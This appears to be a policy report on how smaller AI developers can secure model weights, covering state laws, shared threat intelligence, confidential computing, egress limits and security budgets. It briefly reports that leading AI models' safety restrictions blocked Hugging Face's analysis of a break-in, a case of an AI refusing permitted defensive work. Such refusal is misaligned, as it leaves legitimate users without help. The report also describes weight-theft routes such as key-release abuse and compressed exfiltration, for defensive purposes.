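Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who warn of serious danger. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these duties requires them to describe how they protect their weights.

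SB 53 counts theft of weights as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", although a catastrophe that follows from the theft could count separately. The law therefore does not require a developer to tell the state that a thief has copied its best model unless serious harm follows. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill shows that legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

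According to AEI, New York and Illinois also rely on disclosure and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day. As of October 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in effect. All three could soon cease to apply if the Senate's draft bill passed.

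### Three invented developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented developers used here to compare the thresholds. All of them sell in Europe and in all three states, and none belongs to a larger group. Alder has 80 employees.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $30 million | $400 million | $5 billion |
| Operations used in training | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
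| EU security duties | Yes, with simpler paperwork | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | None | Basic disclosure and incident reports | Also a published framework that covers weight security |
| Heavier duties in New York and Illinois from 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| SAFE-AI, if enacted | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Most it could pay in SAFE-AI fines, at 2% of revenue | $600,000 | $8 million | $100 million |

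The European entries assume that none of the three qualifies for the exemption for models less capable than an open-weight model. Alder is the most likely to qualify, and if it did, the code would not require it to take any security measures.

California's SB 53 doesn't apply to Alder at all because Alder's model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The model could still be harmful. If the compute needed for a given result still halves every eight months, as Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, Alder's model could match one trained with 10^26 operations about 14 months earlier. Alder would probably stay outside the law even if it retrained another developer's frontier model, since SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

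The rules differ most in how they treat Birch. Its model is well over California's compute threshold, so it counts as a frontier model, but Birch's revenue is too low for it to be required to explain how it protects the weights. SAFE-AI, which ignores revenue when assigning tiers, would give Birch the same duties as Cedar, a company with more than twelve times its revenue. If meeting those duties cost both companies the same amount, Birch would spend a share of its revenue more than twelve times as large as Cedar's.

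A revenue threshold exempts low-revenue firms that may hold dangerous models, while a compute threshold can impose duties suited to large companies on a firm that cannot afford them. California applies its heavier duties only to firms above both thresholds. This keeps the burden low, but it is a weak answer to the argument that small firms with dangerous models should not be exempt.

The cap on fines has a similar effect. Fines for a critical violation under SAFE-AI would start at $10 million, which is more than either Alder or Birch could be made to pay. An order to stop training would worry them far more than a fine. Cedar has little to fear from California's maximum penalty of $1 million, which is 0.02% of its annual revenue.

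### The objection that rules favour incumbents

Critics argue that security rules will protect the largest companies from competition, extending Perault's complaint about AI regulation in general. Mitch and colleagues take the concern seriously, warning that strict standards could keep smaller companies out of the market and that rigid ones tend to favour firms with plenty of resources. They point to defence contracting, where many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that security requirements are a significant barrier, and some give up on defence work.

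Large companies sometimes support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. That is a poor explanation for why Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53, because the law's heavier duties fall on companies like Anthropic and not on smaller ones. The objection that a rule favors large companies is much stronger against SAFE-AI, which would give Birch and Cedar the same duties, and against the European code, which relaxes reporting requirements for small firms but not security requirements.

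Supporters of regulation reply that a regulator can scale its requirements to each developer's risk and capacity. SAFE-AI would do this through its tiers, its cap on fines and an assessment of the burden on industry before the rules took effect. Its outcome-based targets would also let a developer choose the cheapest method that worked. A firm with one model and a few servers might isolate the weights in a locked room instead of buying the monitoring software that a company with several data centres needs.

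This reply is weak because risk and capacity can call for different duties. Both support light duties for Alder, which has modest revenue and a model that may be no better than a free one, and heavy duties for Cedar. But Birch has a high-risk model and limited means, so duties scaled to risk may cost more than it can afford, while duties scaled to capacity will leave its weights exposed. Mitch and colleagues concede that proportionality is hard to get right and that mistakes can put small and medium-sized businesses at a disadvantage.

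Critics and supporters could agree more easily if someone else paid part of the cost. When the US government could not relax its security requirements for defence contractors, it offered small businesses free counselling and compliance training. CISA and the National Security Agency already test some contractors' defences for free, and SAFE-AI would extend that service to AI developers. Similar help from a government could reduce what Birch has to spend to meet the same standard as Cedar.

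## The view that developers should share services and pool funding

Birch could use free security tests from a government agency without hiring its own team of attackers. Supporters of pooled security want firms to jointly fund and share much of the other security work a developer needs. Analysts may take months to work out how a hacking group gets into AI companies, but sending their report to one more developer costs almost nothing. The same is true of a method for testing a server's defences, a program that finds badly configured storage, or research on keeping weights encrypted. When each developer produces these things separately, most pay for work that someone has already done, and a small firm may go without.

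Attackers already work together. Gekker and colleagues point out that hostile states share tools and coordinate their campaigns, while defenders often operate in isolation.

Shared services are prone to free riding. In a hypothetical case, a testing tool costs $2 million to build and would save each of ten developers $500,000. Together they would save $5 million, but none of them would build the tool alone, and each would prefer the other nine to pay. A group can solve this by withholding alerts or experts from firms that don't contribute, but it can't withhold a tool that anyone may download, so a sponsor usually has to pay for the tool. However, a small firm that downloads a free tool takes nothing away from other users, and it may prevent a theft that would have harmed outsiders. Free riding does more harm when the service depends on what members supply, such as reports of attacks.

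### Sharing information about attacks

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body that passes on warnings about attacks. Suppose attackers hide malicious code in a software package that developers use to clean training data. Alder finds it and tells other developers which file to look for and which server the code contacts. Birch can then check its machines the same day, instead of learning months later that someone has copied its dataset.

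The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership and wanted to avoid duplicating private groups' work. Neither outlet reported a fee or any conditions for joining.

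The government does not appear to have launched the centre by early November 2026. By then CISA's role was also less certain. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the administration's new AI task force had left the agency out.

Gekker and colleagues suggest funding a body of this kind through membership fees, and tying some benefits to members' own reports so that no member only receives information. Both rules could be hard on small firms. A flat fee of $50,000 would hardly matter to Cedar but might leave Alder unable to pay a part-time engineer. With a fee of 0.01% of revenue, Alder would pay $3,000 and Cedar $500,000, which Cedar might accept if small members gave it early warning of attacks. A quota of reports would be harder to make fair, because a firm that doesn't monitor its systems has little to report.

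In July 2026 the White House set up a coordination group for a different purpose, which is to handle the very large numbers of software flaws that new AI models can find. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, called Gold Eagle. Participants use the clearinghouse to avoid looking for the same flaws twice, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. The government declined to name the companies involved, but Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that they include developers of open-source models, so some smaller firms might be among them.

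CISA and the Treasury have since launched software that sorts incoming vulnerability reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how the arrangement will handle liability and confidentiality. Alder would learn little about who is trying to steal its weights. It would benefit mainly from faster fixes to the ordinary software on its servers, and it would get many of those fixes without joining.

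The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, already shares information specific to AI. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says that the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, with examples such as attempts to corrupt training data. But the Forum's *Membership* requires evidence that a firm has the expertise and resources "to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models." Cedar would probably meet this test and Alder would not. Birch has trained a model above California's compute threshold, so it might qualify if it could show it had the resources.

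Three of the founders are also planning a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares the proposed body to FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. Smaller developers might eventually be able to use its test methods, but their largest competitors would have chosen those methods.

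Rival developers can cooperate against a common threat. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that in April 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to train imitations on their models' answers. This is encouraging, but it was an easy case, because reporting a suspicious customer reveals little about a company's own mistakes. Reporting a theft of weights means admitting that the company's security failed, and a start-up might have to do so while negotiating with investors.

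Gekker and colleagues propose removing names, combining reports, and limiting who can see the details. But anonymity works badly in a small group. If a body has six members and only one trains models on medical records, the others will know who reported a loss of medical records. Admitting many small developers would make it easier to hide the source of a report, so even the largest members have a reason to admit them.

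Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts cooperation between competitors. Telling a rival which server an attack came from is very different from agreeing on prices, but agreeing that everyone will delay a release until a flaw is fixed is closer to what the law forbids. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share. Gekker and colleagues recommend separating security work from commercial coordination and creating legal protection for firms that share in good faith. A standard agreement would help Alder most, since it could sign without paying lawyers to write one. Keeping small rivals out could itself raise a competition problem if membership gave the largest developers a real advantage.

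A small developer that wants to share information now can apply to join CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. CISA's playbook for partners explains how to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily, what legal protections apply, and what the agency does with a report. Unlike the Forum, the collaborative has no frontier-model test for membership, but a firm still needs someone with the time to read the warnings and act on them.

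### Sharing tools

Gekker and colleagues propose a resource hub, a free public collection of security tools, guidance and training materials. A curator would note what each tool is good for, when someone last checked it, and whether it is out of date. A short "Start here" section would help developers who aren't security experts. One person or a small team could begin the work, so a sponsor might need to pay only a few salaries. The hub would link to existing resources such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

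A hub would save Alder's only security engineer from having to compare twenty scanning programs, but she would still have to install one, connect it to the firm's cloud accounts and investigate its alerts.

Nvidia and 36 other companies plan to share open models, data and defensive software through the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported the alliance's launch on July 27, 2026. Microsoft is a member, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not.

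An attack earlier that month showed why a small firm might want such tools. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use leading American models to analyse a break-in, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A developer that runs an open model on its own machines can investigate an attack without asking another company for permission or sending it logs. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to promote this approach, because it sells the chips that run the models. Non-members could use only what the alliance publishes openly.

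Large laboratories give selected organisations access to their models for cyber defence. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, announced a pilot in which participants use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to repair first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) lists the participants as state, local, tribal and territorial governments and critical infrastructure organisations, and Alder is neither.

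Gold notes that some AI companies have also delayed wide releases of their most capable models so that chosen partners could fix software flaws first. A small developer that is not a partner gets the repaired software later and has to wait for the model used to find the flaws. The companies could admit smaller developers to these programmes at little cost. It is less clear whether they want to help competitors, and a small developer might hesitate to give a rival's model access to its training code.

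### Paying for security together

Public money could close some of the gap between what a firm would spend on security for its own benefit and what would be best for everyone. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, raising the security budget to the socially best level left the developer $1.93 million worse off but saved other people $6.25 million. A government could offer a $2 million grant on condition that the developer spent the full $5.32 million on security. The developer would come out slightly ahead, and the public would save more than three times what it paid. The condition is essential because the developer could otherwise use the grant to replace money it already planned to spend. A firm short of cash might still be unable to find the remaining $3.32 million.

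Most proposals for public-private partnerships are for frontier developers. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and require government support. A government has powers that a company lacks, such as running secure sites and countering foreign spies. These estimates are based on the resources of a large laboratory, so they are a poor guide to how soon Alder could reach even SL3.

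The form of the funding also matters. Gekker and colleagues mention direct funding, tax incentives, and promises to buy from developers with verified security. An ordinary tax deduction is worth little to a start-up that makes no profit, and a promise of government contracts doesn't help a firm that sells only to hospitals. Birch would benefit more from a direct grant. It would also have to plan around the length of these arrangements, since existing American partnerships often have contracts of more than twenty years, much longer than many start-ups last.

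Governments and philanthropies could help more firms by paying for research and publishing the results. Confidential computing, for example, requires a developer to check that a remote machine has genuine hardware running approved software before sending weights to it. Manufacturers share no common format for this check. A grant could pay a team to write one verification program that works with all of their systems, which developers such as Alder could then download. Grants could also fund a record of past incidents or a standard set of audit documents.

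Grants like these avoid the free-riding problem because the funder does not need users to pay. But security tools need updates when attackers find ways around them, and once a grant runs out, a funder may be less interested in paying for maintenance than in launching new projects. Government support can also change. SC Media notes that American states and towns have taken on more of their own cyber defence after changes in federal support for the ISAC that serves them. There are few public figures on how much governments and philanthropies spend on research that smaller AI developers could use.

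### Sharing experts

Red teams are specialists who attack an organisation's systems with its permission. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial red teams can generally imitate crime syndicates and some capable state agencies, though often at high cost. No commercial team can fully imitate a top-priority operation by a leading state. A government team could come closer, because it has intelligence about how such attackers work.

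They propose written specifications for the most demanding tests, which are meant for developers that expect attacks by powerful states. The specifications would cover the testing team's skills, its budget and what it may do. For instance, the team might start with an employee's password to imitate an insider. The specifications could also set deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent problems and four for other serious ones. Cedar could assign dozens of engineers to the repairs, but Alder might need a month to finish the urgent ones, so a shorter test of its most important systems would probably help it more.

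Several smaller developers could hire the same commercial red team in turn. The team would get better at testing AI systems with each client and could warn other clients about common mistakes. It would also see the defences of competing firms, so each contract would need strict rules on what the testers may disclose. Small firms might get more from purple-teaming, in which the attackers work alongside the defenders and immediately show them what they missed.

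Monitoring is well suited to sharing because attacks can happen at any hour, and staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. Gekker and colleagues suggest that an ISAC could run joint response plans and meetings of analysts, but this is much less than watching every member's systems. Commercial companies already sell continuous monitoring, so developers could negotiate a group contract without waiting for a new institution. A service with access to ten developers would be a very attractive target. Giving it only a read-only copy of each developer's logs, and no access to their weights, would limit the damage.

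Pooling saves less on staff vetting, because someone has to investigate each person separately. Firms mainly need investigative powers they don't have. An ordinary commercial check covers criminal records and past jobs. An American government clearance investigation can also cover finances, foreign contacts and travel, and lying to the investigators can have legal consequences. Gekker and colleagues want the government to adapt this system for people with access to sensitive weights, training data and code. As evidence of the threat, they cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get American technology jobs, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

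A developer can't currently get a government clearance for a new employee on request. The proposed system would need new legal authority, and frontier developers working on classified projects would probably get access first. This also limits information sharing, since a firm with no cleared staff can't receive classified warnings. Small firms also have more to lose from intrusive checks. If two of Alder's five best researchers refuse to discuss their medical history or wait months for approval, the firm may lose a large part of its expertise.

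### How one expert panel ranked the ideas

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues scored many of these proposals alongside others. At a workshop, fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) rated each project's importance. Seven others estimated how much effort each would take. The paper describes participants only by sector and expertise, so it does not show whether any worked for a smaller developer.

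The importance ratings ran from 1 to 5, but the researchers converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

"Effort" here includes organisational difficulty as well as money. The table's last column is a judgement based on the proposals, not part of the panel's scoring.

| Proposal | Average importance | Cost-effectiveness | Who could use it most easily |
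|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | Any developer |
| Specifications for elite red teams | 18.00 | 1.27 | Frontier developers |
| Protocols for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 | Any developer |
| Government vetting of sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 | Frontier developers |
| Public-private partnerships for large investments | 38.50 | 0.17 | Frontier developers |
| Government threat intelligence for laboratories | 46.75 | 0.14 | Developers with cleared staff |
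| An ISAC or similar body | 37.89 | 0.08 | Depends on its membership rules |

The hub ranked first among all the projects for cost-effectiveness, but that ranking depends on one person's vote. Although the paper does not give individual votes, only one set of whole-number importance ratings from the twelve voters fits the hub's published average and spread, and it includes a single 5. Without that vote, the hub's average importance would fall to about 0.45 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.12, far outside the top ten. The hub may still be worth building because it is cheap, but its ranking is weak evidence that it should take priority over the other projects.

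The headline ranking for information sharing is also a misleading guide to the value of the ISAC. Gekker and colleagues merged three proposals and ranked the result second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The importance rank came from government threat intelligence, and the cost-effectiveness rank came from the reporting protocols. The ISAC alone scored 0.08. The formula also divides by the number of existing efforts, as if they shared the work equally. A group that admits only frontier developers could therefore lower a new ISAC's score, even though Alder cannot join that group.

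Irregular, the company that employs three of the authors, could profit from the auditing protocols, red-team specifications and public-private partnerships, all of which align with services it sells, according to the paper's disclosure statement. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the authors co-founded the company and own shares in it. The disclosure does not list the hub or the reporting protocols as matching Irregular's business. The reporting protocols scored fairly well on both measures, and a firm with forty employees could adopt them before anyone decides who will run the AI-ISAC.

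## The view that smaller developers should rent secured infrastructure

Someone at the developer still has to act on a shared warning or install a free tool. Supporters of renting would leave more of this work to the company that owns the machines. A firm that trains and serves its models in someone else's data centre pays for guards, locked server rooms, hardened hardware and round-the-clock monitoring as part of its rent, and doesn't have to recruit staff to provide them.

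Renting turns the fixed cost of security into a variable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that securing a data centre costs $10 million a year and the host charges customers for this in proportion to the machines they use. Alder, with 0.5% of the machines, would pay $50,000 a year, which is less than it would cost to guard its own building day and night.

Many developers already rent machines because buying them is expensive. Under this proposal, smaller developers would choose a host for its security and use features that limit what the host can see. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that the infrastructure provider can read anything in memory on an ordinary rented machine. Encrypting the weights in storage does not prevent this, because the machine has to decrypt them to run the model.

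### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing closes this gap with an enclave, an isolated part of a machine that the machine's own operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for running a model this way. (Pattern Labs is the former name of Irregular, the security company.) In outline, it works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with the host. A separate key service holds the decryption key.
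2. The processor has a hardware identity, a secret signing key that outsiders can trace back to the manufacturer.
3. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the code inside it and signs a report containing that fingerprint. This is attestation. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer approved. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this enclave can open.
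5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its isolated memory and runs the model.
6. Customers' questions arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted.

If an employee of the host copies Alder's stored files, he can't read them. If he alters the program so that it also saves the weights to a disk, the fingerprint no longer matches and the key service does not send the key.

The isolation also has to cover the graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the computing. Recent Nvidia GPUs can join the protected area and encrypt data traveling between them and the main processor.

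### What hosts offer and what the protection costs

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of confidential computing. Google Cloud documents confidential machines with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Cohere, a smaller developer, uses the technology in a service that it says hides customers' prompts from the cloud provider and from Cohere's own staff. The same hardware can also protect model weights.

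*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running on the same machine with the protection on and off. The last column of the table converts the results into the extra computing a developer would have to rent to do the same work. If the protection reduces output by a fraction p, the developer needs 1/(1 − p) times as many machine-hours.

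| Work | Loss of speed | Extra cost per $1 million of rent |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions on four GPUs, well configured | 1.5% | $15,000 |
| Answering questions on eight GPUs, well configured | 3% | $31,000 |
| Answering questions on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% | $520,000–$640,000 |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% | $110,000–$150,000 |

These cost estimates assume that the host charges the same rent with the protection on. Asad and Grunseid gave no rental prices, so any surcharge would be extra. They also work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025), a study led from ETH Zurich, found losses of 4–8% on the older H100 chips, which shrank as the workload grew.

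The large loss in the third row comes from software. With the protection on, the GPU had to wait after each step while the machine copied out the result. A patched version of the software removed nearly all of this delay. A developer therefore needs an engineer who knows which settings and patches to use, which is another fixed cost. If a host supplied a correctly configured system, each small tenant would not have to work this out.

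The training figure is less useful to a firm like Alder, whose model would need far more than eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine and did not measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to handle.

Governments also provide computing power. The EU's AI Factories give start-ups and smaller firms access to public supercomputers, while the United States set up its National AI Research Resource pilot mainly for researchers and educators. Using a public computer does not by itself protect the weights on it, so before sending valuable weights to one, a developer should find out whether it supports attestation and which administrators can read its memory.

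### What remains exposed

A thief who can get the key service to release the key may not need to break the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key.

| Location of the key | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's key service | Easiest to set up | The host, or whoever takes over the developer's administrator account, could change the rules for releasing the key |
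| A server the developer runs | The host can't change the rules | The developer has to secure the server and check attestation reports correctly |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves isolated memory | Difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option. A small firm will probably choose the first because it takes the least engineering, but its protection then depends heavily on a few administrator accounts. Requiring two people to approve any change to the release rules would help, and even a firm of forty people can do that.

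Attestation proves which program is running, but the program may still have a flaw that leaks the weights. If the developer has approved a flawed program, the hardware will correctly report that it is running and the key service will release the key. The same happens if an attacker secretly alters the program before the developer approves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest having two parties build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. They also warn developers to withdraw approval from old versions, since an attacker could start one with a known flaw and request the key.

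Their design protects weights only while a model is answering questions, so someone could still steal them from an unencrypted backup in the developer's office. Gekker and colleagues point out that most current work on confidential computing focuses on this stage, although training systems also hold private datasets and unfinished models. Enclaves also don't protect the copies of training data that contractors open on their own computers.

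Physical attacks are another gap. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device attached to a server's memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as cheap, simple and effective against the latest protections from all three major chipmakers, though the attacker must also compromise the server's operating system. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD planned no fix because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of its product. Intel (2025) also said that such attacks remained out of scope. The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

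The chipmakers' position is reasonable if the data centre keeps attackers away from the servers, which is part of what the developer pays for. But the host's own technicians have the easiest physical access. Confidential computing protects a developer well against the host's remote administrators but much less against an employee who can open the server, so the developer still has to trust the host to vet and supervise those employees.

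### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who manages to read the weights still has to get a very large file out of the data centre. At the earlier limit of 1 megabyte a second, a 1-terabyte file takes about 11.6 days to leave, however the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its network.

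The limit must leave room for customers' answers, but text takes up very little space. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 250,000 tokens a second. Suppose Alder has a 140-gigabyte model and its customers receive 10,000 tokens a second, or 40 kilobytes. Alder could set the limit at 100 kilobytes a second, and a thief would then need about 16 days to copy out the model, instead of 39 hours at 1 megabyte a second. A small firm's low traffic can therefore make up for its smaller files by allowing a lower limit. The limit needs a safety margin, however, because a thief can compress weights before sending them, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. A developer whose model produces video would also need a much higher limit.

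Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Unusually heavy outgoing traffic can reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

A tenant needs the host's help to do this well. If Alder's administrator account controls the limit, a thief who takes over the account can raise it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that also calls for specially built facilities, calls for hardware to enforce the limit so that it works even if other defences fail. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, and a small tenant would probably depend on the host's staff to load and ship them. It would also make sense to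 train and serve a model in the same building, since the limit would make moving a terabyte to another building over the network as slow for the developer as for a thief.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. It would take in questions and return answers but have no command for copying the weights. It would also have no general operating system, so an attacker would have much less software to exploit than in an enclave.

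Banks and other firms already keep encryption keys in sealed devices, but those contain fairly simple chips. A secure weight module would need something close to a full GPU inside the case. It would also have to detect tampering by a well-funded state and erase its contents in response. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing that level of tamper resistance would take 18 months to four years, and say the complete module is probably several years from production. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

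Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers. The proposed device runs only finished models, so the weights would have to be kept elsewhere during training. Its designers intend it for the most sensitive systems, and smaller developers would probably get access later, by renting it from a large host.

### Renting from a competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models or sell access to them, so a small developer may be renting infrastructure from a competitor. This creates a conflict of interest if the host can read the developer's weights or data.

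The hosts' best reply is that they can't access their tenants' data. Amazon says it designed its Nitro system so that none of its operators can access a customer's data, and it includes this promise in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such claims are hard for outsiders to check, but that a third party did verify Amazon's. Attestation also lets tenants withhold a key from a machine running unapproved code. Tenants then have to trust the chipmakers, which sell to many hosts and have less reason to favour one of them.

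Confidential computing also reduces how much know-how a developer has to share with its host. When a cloud company runs another firm's model as a managed service, its engineers may learn how to operate large models efficiently. Gekker and colleagues argue that a developer could instead run the service itself on the host's hardware, without giving the host as much access to its technology. NVIDIA, which would sell the chips, proposes a similar arrangement in which customers own the machines and keep them on site, but the developer keeps control of the weights. Alder could use this arrangement to sell a model to a hospital that won't send records to a cloud.

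Encryption does not stop a host from using its control over the machines. Cohere acknowledges that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart its encrypted service, and that traffic patterns remain visible. A host also knows how much computing each tenant buys, which is a good sign of how quickly the tenant is growing. It could raise prices or give its own models priority when chips are scarce.

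The usual protection against this is being able to switch hosts. A developer could keep an encrypted copy of its weights with a second host and occasionally test that the model runs there. Switching is harder with confidential computing because manufacturers have no common attestation format, so the developer may have to rewrite and recheck part of its system. A developer could also rent from a smaller host that doesn't develop models. That avoids the conflict of interest, but the smaller host may have a weaker security team, and better security is much of the reason to rent.

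### Many firms' weights in one place

Renting also concentrates valuable models in a few data centres. Suppose ten developers protect their own weights, and each has an independent 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year. Thieves will take an average of 0.5 models a year, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one developer will lose its weights. If all ten move to a more secure host with a 2% annual chance of a breach that exposes every tenant, the average falls to 0.2 models a year, but the chance of losing all ten at once rises from practically zero to 2%.

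These numbers are invented, and the 2% could be too low because ten models in one place will attract better attackers than one model would. If those attackers raised the chance of a breach above 5%, moving would make things worse even on average.

Hosts can reduce this risk by keeping tenants separate. If each developer holds its own key, someone who breaks into the host's storage gets only encrypted files. A flaw in the processors would be harder to contain, since many hosts use the same chips. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists weaknesses in confidential computing hardware in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Spreading ten developers across three hosts gives little protection against such a flaw if all three hosts use the same processor.

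A developer may still prefer the shared host, because its own risk falls from 5% to 2% and it has little reason to care whether nine other firms lose their weights on the same day. The public has more reason to care, although the harm may not grow in proportion to the number of models stolen. If the ten models have similar abilities, a thief who has one gains little from the other nine.

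## What is known about smaller developers' spending and protection

Nobody appears to publish regular figures on what smaller AI developers spend to protect model weights or training data. Private companies rarely have to report such budgets. American securities rules require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk, but not what they spend on it. In its October 2026 filing for a share sale, for example, Anthropic warns of state hackers, insiders and spies who apply for jobs under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Founders sometimes discuss security spending, as those of Town and Modal did in September 2026, but usually without giving amounts. Job advertisements are also a poor guide, because a firm of forty people may give security work to an engineer with another title or hire an outside company.

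The remaining evidence about spending comes from surveys of other kinds of companies, which are a rough guide. The evidence about protection is also indirect and comes mostly from leaked credentials, published policies and outside ratings.

### Security budgets at other companies

IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 587 security chiefs, mostly at American companies, conducted between April and August that year. On average, their companies spent 0.69% of revenue on security, and security made up 10.9% of the IT budget. Staff accounted for 39% of security spending, software for 29% and outsourcing for 12%. Only 13% of the respondents, or about 76 people, worked at companies with revenue below $100 million, and the survey has no separate category for AI developers.

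The table applies these averages to the three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. All of its budgets are estimates based on other industries. The last two columns treat computing costs as the IT budget. They use Anthropic's ratios of computing and infrastructure costs to revenue, which were 201% in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

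| | Annual revenue | 0.69% of revenue | 10.9% of computing costs, if those are 55% of revenue | 10.9% of computing costs, if those are 201% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $30 million | $207,000 | $1.8 million | $6.6 million |
| Birch | $400 million | $2.8 million | $24 million | $88 million |
| Cedar | $5 billion | $34.5 million | $300 million | $1.1 billion |

The highest estimate for each firm is about 32 times the lowest, which makes the benchmarks nearly useless for setting an AI developer's budget. The lowest is probably too low, because a start-up can own an expensive model long before it has much revenue. If Alder spent 39% of its $207,000 on staff, that would be about $81,000, which probably wouldn't pay for one experienced security engineer in San Francisco. The highest is probably too high, because a developer that doubles its rented chips in the same data centre doesn't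 need a second security team, and its rent already covers the host's guards and monitoring.

The surveys are more useful for comparing large and small companies. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* gives security's 2025 share of IT operating costs as 6.3% at small organisations, 7.1% at midsize ones, 7.0% at large ones and 6.9% at very large ones. These shares are lower than in the IANS survey, at least partly because Avasant counts only operating costs. The differences between sizes are small, but if part of the cost of security is fixed, the same share buys less protection at a small company.

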